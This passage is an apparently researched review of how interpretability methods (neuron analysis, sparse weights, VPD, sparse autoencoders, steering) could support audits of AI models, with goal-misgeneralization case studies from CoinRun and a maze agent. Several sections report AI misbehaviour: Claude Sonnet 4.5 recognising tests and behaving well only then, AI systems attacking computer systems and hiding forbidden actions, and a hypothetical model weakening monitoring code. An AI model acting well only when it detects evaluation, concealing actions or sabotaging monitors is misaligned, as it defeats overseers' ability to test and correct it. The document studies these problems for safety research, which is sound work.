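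This objection matters for audits because an auditor often cares about unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An unwanted behaviour could also be a rare mode of a neuron whose description is otherwise right. The 2.9% figure has the same limitation, because it is an average over text and would hardly change if a rare behaviour disappeared along with the weak activations.

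A study of other models suggests that the job also grows as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep on every token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. Between the smallest and largest models tested, the number rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite.

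inneratom-ai also question the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left alone another expert that is always on. Counting that expert as well, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a limited range of tokens. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used.

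A larger count makes a complete account longer, though it does not mean that each neuron is harder to read. If people failed to understand even 3% of 286,000 neurons, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained on a single token. The number may be much smaller for a particular behaviour, because many of the neurons active on a token have nothing to do with that behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied this easier problem and found sparse circuits made of neurons.

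Readable neurons also wouldn't remove superposition from the whole model. Across all its layers, a large transformer has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions they write to cannot all be perpendicular. Even if each neuron had a single clear function, its output could still overlap with others in the stream, where the attention heads read it. These neurons are also only in the MLPs, so describing every one would not explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

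If Cammarata's hypothesis is right, auditors would have separable parts, a way to find them, and mostly correct descriptions of them. The letting agency's auditors would still need to show that the descriptions hold on new inputs, and to notice a penalty that might be spread over hundreds of readable neurons.

### Training networks with few connections

Another way to avoid decomposition is to train a network that is readable from the start. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI did this in 2025 with sparse weights. Training forces most of the network's weights to be zero, which removes the connections they represent.

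Limiting connections leaves fewer routes to check. If each neuron takes input from 1,000 others, 1,000,000 two-step routes lead to each neuron. If each takes input from only 10, there are 100, and a person can look at all of them. Limiting connections may also discourage neurons with several meanings, which Bricken and colleagues could not prevent by limiting how many neurons were active. Unlike a limit on active neurons, a limit on connections penalizes a neuron for responding to two features, because the neuron then needs about twice as many connections to detect both features and favour two next words.

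A drawback of keeping most weights at zero is that the network has fewer ways to reduce its training loss. With the same number of neurons, the best network under this restriction can't do better than the best network without it, and may do much worse. Developers might accept this for a model that makes a narrow, high-stakes decision, as some hospitals might for a readable model of pneumonia risk. They are less likely to accept it for a leading general-purpose model if their competitors don't.

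An auditor also can't rely on a readable new network to learn what an existing network does, since the two may use different cues. The sparse models are more useful for audits if ordinary networks contain similar mechanisms in a more tangled form, but that is still a guess.

### Partial understanding and simple tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team now works directly on problems on the way to safe general AI, choosing those where its skills are most useful. Near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach to them, and the field's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding. They do not say that more ambitious work is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would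 succeed with time.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations with a given number of features. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew how useful a somewhat smaller error was. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders could do. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

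The team therefore recommends proxy tasks. Success on a proxy task can be measured today and would be evidence of progress towards a goal that matters later. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, for example, a proxy task might be to stop a current model from recognising them. Researchers start with the simplest method that could work and move to complicated ones only if it fails. Nanda still wants people to follow their curiosity, but within limits. The team aims to explore for about two weeks, then looks for a measurable task that would show whether it has found anything true and useful.

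One such task is to explain suspicious behaviour. Suppose a model puts a serious security flaw into code that monitors other AI systems. It might be confused, or it might be trying to weaken the monitoring. Developers would need good evidence about which it was to respond properly, and Nanda thinks interpretability researchers could provide that evidence without explaining the rest of the model.

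Anthropic's team changed its approach later, and its reasons have more to do with what models can now do. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to such actions, which often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time. A second reason is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team now focuses on finding misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research, including on how training generalises.

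Both teams are still interested in what happens inside models, but they doubt that they should explain a whole model before using what they can already find.

### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the measured rate fell to 0%. The tests had stopped working because Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

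Anthropic's interpretability team used steering to reduce this awareness. As Nanda describes it, they compared the model's activations on prompts that amounted to "you're in a test" with those on prompts that amounted to "you are talking to a real user". The difference is a direction in activation space:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted this direction while the model ran, so that an activation h became

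h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the steering. With the direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of the tests.

The method needs only a contrast between prompts and a subtraction, not a dictionary of features or a circuit. Nanda points out that the field's earlier pursuit of near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result. The work also became possible only recently, because earlier models could not recognise tests well enough for anyone to study the problem.

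The rise to 8% shows that the clean result was not trustworthy, but 8% might not be the rate at which the unsteered model would misbehave with real users. The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because prompts about tests and prompts about real users may differ in other ways, and subtracting the difference could make the model behave worse for an unrelated reason. To use 8% as an estimate, researchers would also want to know how much the rate changes when they subtract other directions of the same length.

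The team also knew what to look for, because someone had noticed that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests. It was easy to write contrasting prompts that brought out that concept. Nobody could have written such prompts if training had given the model an aim that no one had thought of.

### Whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding

A critic of the DeepMind approach argues that it judges research by two standards that often conflict: whether a method taught us something true about how a model works, and whether it improved a chosen measure of safety. A method can do either without the other. If teams continue only the projects that improve the measure, they will gradually drop work whose main result is understanding, especially since looking inside a model takes more resources than many competing methods.

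The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The descriptions could help people monitor a model, but nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and the first model may describe something the activation does not contain. A team that cared only about its monitoring score might not mind these problems until the descriptions were wrong in a case the score did not cover.

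This warning is fair. A research team can improve a number without improving what it was meant to measure, which is the same kind of problem as with the help-desk assistant, whose training objective counted customers who didn't write back. Nanda and colleagues partly answer the warning by saying that researchers should use a proxy task only if success on it would change their minds about the larger goal. But that depends on judgement, and people can talk themselves into thinking that a task they are good at meets this condition.

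Others object that people who ask how their work will be useful rarely make important discoveries. Newton could not have predicted how a theory of mechanics would benefit the world, especially before he had one. If he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, the world might have lost a great deal. These critics think the DeepMind team is giving up on the kind of science that could one day explain intelligence, and that younger researchers may never learn that anyone aimed for such an explanation.

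Others reply that most progress comes from modest steps, which together could substantially reduce the risk from AI even if none of them solves the whole problem. I find the appeal to Newton weak as a guide to funding, because for every patient programme that produced a great theory, others produced nothing, and we remember the successes. But it does illustrate what we could miss with a two-week limit. Gao's hope that full understanding would survive large changes in how models work is hard to test in two weeks, and if the field funded only short projects, we would never find out whether Gao is right.

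### Testing from outside

Some critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability deserved so much attention. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. When the DeepMind team announced its change, Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

The case for funding tests rather than full decomposition begins with the complexity of neural networks. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and the result may not have a short explanation. Any account simple enough for a person to hold in mind will leave out almost everything, and the fault may lie in the missing detail. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. At that level, an auditor who finds no sign of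 an unwanted aim has examined too little of the model to rule one out.

Researchers can also be wrong about what they think they understand. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

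A test of behaviour avoids these difficulties because it measures what people are worried about. If auditors want to know whether the letting agency's network marks down applicants from one district, they can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address. The test doesn't require the weights, so outsiders can run it on a model that a company keeps secret. They can also run it on a competitor's model or on next year's, even if the design is completely different.

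Tests can also give a definite bound. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs of some kind. The chance that it behaves well on n independent inputs of that kind is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent random tests. So if a model passes all 3,000, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves on less than about one input in 1,000. No current method of splitting a network into parts gives a result as clear as this.

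The bound holds only if the tests are drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in use. A model that can tell tests from real use breaks this condition, however many tests are run, which is why the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 was such weak evidence. Testers can and should make their tests more realistic, but they then need to check whether the model still recognises them as tests. A model may say in its written reasoning that it suspects a test. If more of its reasoning goes unwritten, as Lindsey expects, the absence of such remarks will be weaker evidence that it suspects nothing, and testers will have more reason to look at activations.

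Tests can also miss rare behaviour. A model that fails just under once in 1,000 answers could still fail almost 1,000 times a day if it answers a million questions a day, and a model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase might never do so in a test. Testers also have to think of each check, such as submitting pairs of applications with different addresses. People who look inside models hope to find such faults without having to imagine them first. But many methods for doing this also need prompts that bring out the behaviour, as the Sonnet case and the tests by Wu and Che both show, so the advantage is smaller than it first seems.

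### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement concerns how much effort to spend on distant goals, but several parts of it depend on facts that researchers could establish:

- Do a network's faults show up in the strong, common activations of its neurons? Cammarata's optimism rests mostly on these. If faults tend to lie in weak activations or rare modes, a model could have readable neurons and still hide what an auditor is looking for.
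- Do explanations of neurons or features keep working on text unlike the text that produced them? An auditor could write them down first, and then check whether they predict the model's behaviour on gibberish, malicious prompts or invented processes better than someone who only reads the prompt.
- As models grow, does the work of explaining one behaviour grow with them? The number of neurons a model needs on each token does rise, but that number covers everything the model is doing at that point.
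- Can simple tools find a fault that nobody suspected? The DeepMind team found sparse autoencoders most useful for suggesting unexpected explanations. If that advantage is large, it is a reason to keep some form of decomposition even if simpler tools do better on every known concept.
- How quickly are models getting better at recognising tests and at reasoning without writing it down? If testers can keep up, the case for outside testing remains strong. If they can't, they will need to look at activations, though perhaps only for a few signals such as awareness of being tested.
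- How much time is left before a missed fault could do irreversible harm? A programme that needs 20 years might be the best choice if people have 40, and of little use if they have three.

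## How much of the model the parts account for

An auditor can rely on a list of a network's parts only if the list includes everything important and describes the computation the network performs, not a different one that gives the same answers. Ideally, a second researcher who repeated the work would get the same list.

The most detailed figures on the first two points come from the small four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD. VPD splits the weights into simple pieces and a small remainder, and gives each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every input.

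### What a small rise in loss can hide

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss while keeping different amounts of each piece:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
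| Needed pieces, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with an importance above 0, whole | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every piece, multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5, whole | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column, pretraining compute recovered, shows differences from the original model that are hard to see in the loss, which looks close to the original's in every row. To calculate it, one finds the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the reduced model, then takes the share of the total training computation that the developers had used by then. A model that keeps each piece only in proportion to its importance predicts text about as well as the original did after 9% of its training computation.

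The two columns differ so much because training improves a model quickly at first and then very slowly. This model chooses among 50,277 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The first 9% of training brought the loss down to 2.99, and the other 91% reduced it by only another 0.28. If one instead measures how much of the improvement over uniform guessing the reduced model keeps, the result is

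(10.8 − 2.99) / (10.8 − 2.71) ≈ 97%

Researchers often report a similar percentage for sparse autoencoders, but their baseline is usually the model with the activations deleted instead of uniform guessing. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a forum thread, a reader asks how scores in the high 90s can be compatible with a large loss of effective compute. They can be because the baseline is so weak that almost any model that has learned basic grammar and common words scores well against it.

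Compute recovered is also an imperfect measure, because two models with the same loss can make different mistakes. The 9% therefore doesn't mean the pieces lack whatever the model learned in the last 91% of training. The figure also depends on how long the developers trained the model. If they continued long after it had nearly stopped improving, even a tiny rise in loss would correspond to a large share of the compute. Another participant in the thread thinks autoencoders may be useful despite a large gap, and would judge them by how much they help with practical tasks.

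The table also hints that VPD calls too many pieces unneeded. Random removal leaves, on average, half of each piece with an importance of 0 and gives a loss of 2.84. Removing those pieces completely raises the loss to 2.94. If they contributed nothing, removing the other half should not have made the predictions worse.

The only earlier figure that Bushnaq and colleagues found for comparison comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Rewriting a single layer of GPT-4 with those features left it performing about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. VPD appears to do better, at 8% to 27% with nearly all of its model's weight matrices replaced, but that model is far smaller, and the comparison assumes that both models' developers stopped training at similarly efficient points. The GPT-4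 figure mainly shows that VPD is not the only method that leaves a large gap.

### Removal chosen to do damage

Random removal tests a decomposition under typical conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran an adversarial search, which adjusts the pieces' multipliers step by step to do the most damage. The team measured the damage as a divergence between the original model's probabilities p and the altered model's probabilities q:

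D = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. A value of 0 means that the predictions are identical.

After 20 steps of the search, the divergence was 0.83. On a geometric average, the altered model gave the tokens that the original expected about 44% as much probability as the original did. Its text still made some sense. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability could not have a divergence above 10.8, so by 160 steps the altered model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens and doing far worse than guessing.

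Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness. Under superposition, a network can contain many circuits that are idle on a given input but still add a little interference. Suppose 400 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.2. If a search removes only the negative contributions, the roughly 200 that remain add up to about 2. The output changes a lot even though none of these circuits was doing anything useful. A test that did not allow such changes would count all 400 circuits as needed and make the explanation too long to be useful.

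To prevent the search from exploiting such noise, the researchers make it use the same multipliers on many texts at once, since interference that happens to add up on one text should cancel on others. The figures above already include this restriction, with 128 texts in a batch, so the collapse at 160 steps is hard to blame entirely on noise and probably reflects some systematic flaws in the decomposition. The researchers say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that a better search during training could improve it substantially.

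They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals people would really carry out. Someone who wants a model to forget biology would remove the parts it needs for biology and want its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. If the decomposition is robust to removals like that, a failure that only a long search can find may not matter.

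### Why the model writes "her"

An explanation can reproduce a model's answer and still leave out most of what produces it. In "The princess lost her crown", for example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her".

They first used a lenient test, which removes everything outside the set at once. Six pieces passed, and they form two routes:

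- Four pieces carry the information that the princess is female. Two in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last layer's attention move the signal to the position of "lost", where it makes "her" more likely.
- Two pieces in the third layer's MLP respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

The probability of "her" depends on which other pieces are present alongside these six. With only the six, it rises to 0.895, and with random fractions of the others added, it is 0.969. The explanation also passes a simple check on a new sentence, since the same six pieces predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown". But when a four-step search chooses which other pieces to put back, the probability falls below 0.0005.

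The rise from 0.586 to 0.895 should already have been a warning. The search for the set rewarded a high probability for "her", not a match with the original model, so it could discard parts that favoured other words, along with the parts that normally suppress those words. The whole model contains both, so a set that omits both doesn't explain why the model predicts "her".

Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the search with a strict test that included random and adversarial removal, and this time they needed 150 pieces. The most influential were almost exactly the original six, so the two routes in the short explanation were real. The probability of "her" was 1.000 with all other pieces removed, but 0.443 under adversarial removal, about three quarters of the original value, so even the larger set is incomplete. The researchers don't claim to understand what all 150 pieces do.

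The companion sentence, "The prince lost his crown", suggests what the six pieces leave out. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The strict test keeps 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. The lenient test again finds six. Four of them carry information from "prince", but these are active in both male and female contexts, more often in male ones, so they are not a male counterpart of the female signal. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his".

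They also took the full model and removed the last piece in the route that carries the female signal. The top prediction for the princess became "his". Together, these results suggest that "his" is the default and that the model writes "her" only when something signals a woman, but two sentences are too few to establish this.

An auditor who saw only the six pieces for "princess" would probably conclude that the model links "princess" with "her" just as it links "prince" with "his", and has no preference when a sentence gives no sign of gender. Nothing in the six pieces contradicts this. The model's default to "his" is easy to miss in a minimal explanation, because the search drops whatever isn't needed to produce "her". The auditor would also think that "her" was nearly certain and that no other part of the model could affect it.

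The bracket example from Bushnaq and colleagues supports the strict test. The full model closes the bracket in "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547, and removing a group of attention pieces in the second layer cuts this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the explanation that the strict test produced leaves a probability of 0.021 under adversarial removal. But if one also removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces, the probability stays at about 1.000, which would wrongly suggest that the second layer's attention is irrelevant. Researchers who keep a small circuit and delete everything else can make this mistake with any method, not only with VPD.

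### Whether another run finds the same parts

If decomposition uncovers parts that exist in the network, repeating it from a different random start should give roughly the same parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed. Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired those of one run with those of another to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this twice, first comparing the directions the features read and then the directions they write. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

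Two training runs of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the open model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For an autoencoder with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Many features that appeared in only one run still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words.

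Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of Pythia features were missing from all of eight further autoencoder runs. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features evidently turn up in almost every run and others hardly ever, so an auditor can't make up for the missing ones just by training a few more autoencoders.

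The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) was more reassuring, reporting that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that such results came from smaller dictionaries and an older design. They too found more overlap when autoencoders used a sparsity penalty than when they used the newer top-k rule. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is discouraging because researchers enlarge dictionaries to capture more of a model. They conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

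Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. With a smaller dictionary and a looser definition of a match, the average feature appeared in about 75% of the other runs. As the Pythia figures suggest, most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

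The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both. The unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

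Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features cover much the same regions of activation space in every run, even though the individual features vary. Suppose one run covers a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another covers the same plane with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest directions in the two runs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. An auditor who compared only individual features would think that the runs had found different things.

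This is reassuring for describing a model's ordinary behaviour, but less so for finding hidden faults, because a feature behind a rare fault would also be seldom active and have little effect on average. The unstable features in GPT-2 seem mostly harmless, but a feature for a rare unwanted behaviour could still be unstable.

VPD is even less consistent between training runs. The directions that its pieces read and write have a similarity of about 0.5 between runs, but whole pieces have a similarity of only 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one pieces is the product of their read and write similarities. Untrained pieces score about 0.01, so the runs do have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the model's final predictions, as they train VPD. The directions these transcoders write scored 0.35 to 0.44, which suggests that the training objective causes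 part of the instability. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that their method, which extracts only the mechanisms for chosen inputs, recovers reproducible circuits.

### Readable features in untrained networks

The parts might also reflect the input text and the method used to find them more than anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, training autoencoders on the randomized models, and scoring a language model's descriptions of a sample of the features.

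In the larger models, the scores for trained and randomised networks were similar. In a control where each token received a fresh random representation every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable features depend on the network representing the same word consistently, which even a random network does. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" in an untrained network. Text itself has many properties that each occur rarely, and random weights can preserve much of that structure.

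Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. In a trained model, but not in the randomised ones, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as one would expect if the model was forming more abstract concepts. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that description scores distinguished trained from random networks in one-layer models.

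A high description score does not show that the network learned the feature. Researchers need to test features by ablation or steering and also compare the features' description scores with those from a randomised network.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

For a very small network, one can list every possible explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

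(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answer with everything else removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

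They also tried the opposite approach, which starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. For a mapping to pass, changing a step in the algorithm had to have the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the neurons. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to map them onto the network, including perfect matches for both.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

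One reply is that the circuit test is too easy. It removes everything outside the circuit at once, which is the same lenient test that the six pieces for "her" passed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, but they did not count how many of the 85 circuits would meet this requirement. A stricter test would probably eliminate many circuits, but more than one might remain, since two algorithms passed even the test that intervenes on neurons.

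Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, and the two make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that training may succeed partly because many settings of the weights work about equally well, and that there could likewise be many equally good ways to split the weights into parts.

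This reply is convincing for XOR, because there are only four intended input combinations and every valid explanation gives the right answer on all of them. But a language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Two explanations may agree on every sentence researchers have tried and disagree on the next one, just as an intended and an unintended function can agree on all the training data. In that case, it matters a great deal which explanation is right.

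### What would settle the matter

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. By this definition, two decompositions with no parts in common can both be good if they lead to the same correct predictions. A decisive experiment would therefore compare the predictions that decompositions lead to rather than their parts.

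Researchers could decompose one network several times from different random starts and give each result to a separate group of auditors. Each group would then predict what the network does on inputs unlike those used for the decomposition. For example, they might predict which pronoun the small language model is most likely to produce after "The engineer lost". The groups would write down their answers before anyone ran the network, and another group would make predictions without seeing any parts.

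If the groups with the parts made the same correct predictions and did clearly better than the group without them, the differences between their lists would hardly matter. If decompositions that reproduce the model equally well led to contradictory predictions, at least some of them would describe computations that the network doesn't perform, and we couldn't tell which from their reconstruction scores.

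Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a more realistic test of robustness than an adversarial search with no limit on its steps. The search would concentrate on combinations of pieces that the model needs for other texts, because researchers would add these pieces when joining an explanation of one sentence to explanations of others. If predictions stayed nearly the same under this test, the collapse at 320 steps would be a minor worry. If they collapsed here too, researchers could not build an account of the whole model by explaining one sentence after another.

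## Whether the parts reveal the objective a model pursues

Even an incomplete decomposition could be useful if it showed what objective a model pursues. Researchers have looked for such objectives directly, first in small agents that play video games and later in language models. The part they find may be an objective, meaning that the network uses it to choose actions, or it may be only a cue the network responds to or a summary of how the network behaves. It also matters whether the researchers knew about the fault before they looked inside.

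### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In training, the coin always sits against a wall at the right end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* moved the coin to random places after training. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

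Such an agent still hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect better dodging. More varied training fixes the fault. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

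The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor. The critic gave high values near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running through the wall every time it got there (114 times), although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour therefore fits the objective "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall". Someone who had correctly worked out what the critic rated highly would still have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

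Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues took a CoinRun agent apart in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), before anyone had published this failure. They worked out how much each activation in one layer contributed to the critic's estimate of the chance of success, and grouped these contributions into a few directions. The directions matched objects in the game, including buzzsaws, enemies and coins. At one point the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

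They confirmed some of these features by editing the weights. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activation lies along v. After this edit, the agent failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. With buzzsaws made truly invisible, the figure was 32.20%, so the network also had other ways of detecting them.

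*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reports that the same published agent ran past the coins when they were moved, although its coin feature raised the critic's estimate, which suggested that it was pursuing the coin. Jacob Hilton replied that the agent was clearly trying to reach the end of the level.

So the coin feature was a cue, and it suggested the wrong objective. The reason, which Hilton and colleagues had warned about, is that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network can add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and nobody can tell which it is doing on ordinary levels. In levels with moved coins, jbkjr and Langosco found that the coin generally no longer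 raised the estimate. Hilton noted that jbkjr and Langosco had also used those levels to pick out the features, so the method might have missed a weakened coin feature.

This was close to a fair test, because nobody knew about the fault when Hilton and colleagues examined the agent. They didn't find it, but they weren't looking for a wrong objective. They blinded the agent to buzzsaws and some enemies, and might have revealed the fault if they had done the same for coins. An agent that finishes nearly every level without being able to detect coins isn't steering by them, and this test doesn't require moving any coins. The edit would have had to work better than the one for buzzsaws, though, because an agent that could still partly detect coins might finish by steering towards them.

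### The channels that track the cheese

In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the mouse trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region in that corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, this mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

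They first tried to predict from behaviour alone whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner, using 5,000 mazes in which the two routes divide. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the place where the routes divide, was right 82.4% of the time. So the mouse seems to have at least two goals, and which one it pursues depends partly on the maze.

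They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, the activations were strongest where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

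The researchers could redirect the mouse by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set one activation in a cheese channel to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this effect, they averaged the probability of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11, a difference that roughly doubles the chance of walking ten steps without a mistake. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other cheese circuits that they did not find.

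The channels are closer to an objective than the coin feature is, because the mouse uses its full ability to navigate to the location they represent. But they represent only the location. The redirected mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as the original mouse sometimes ignores the cheese, so something else in the network must determine whether the mouse goes there.

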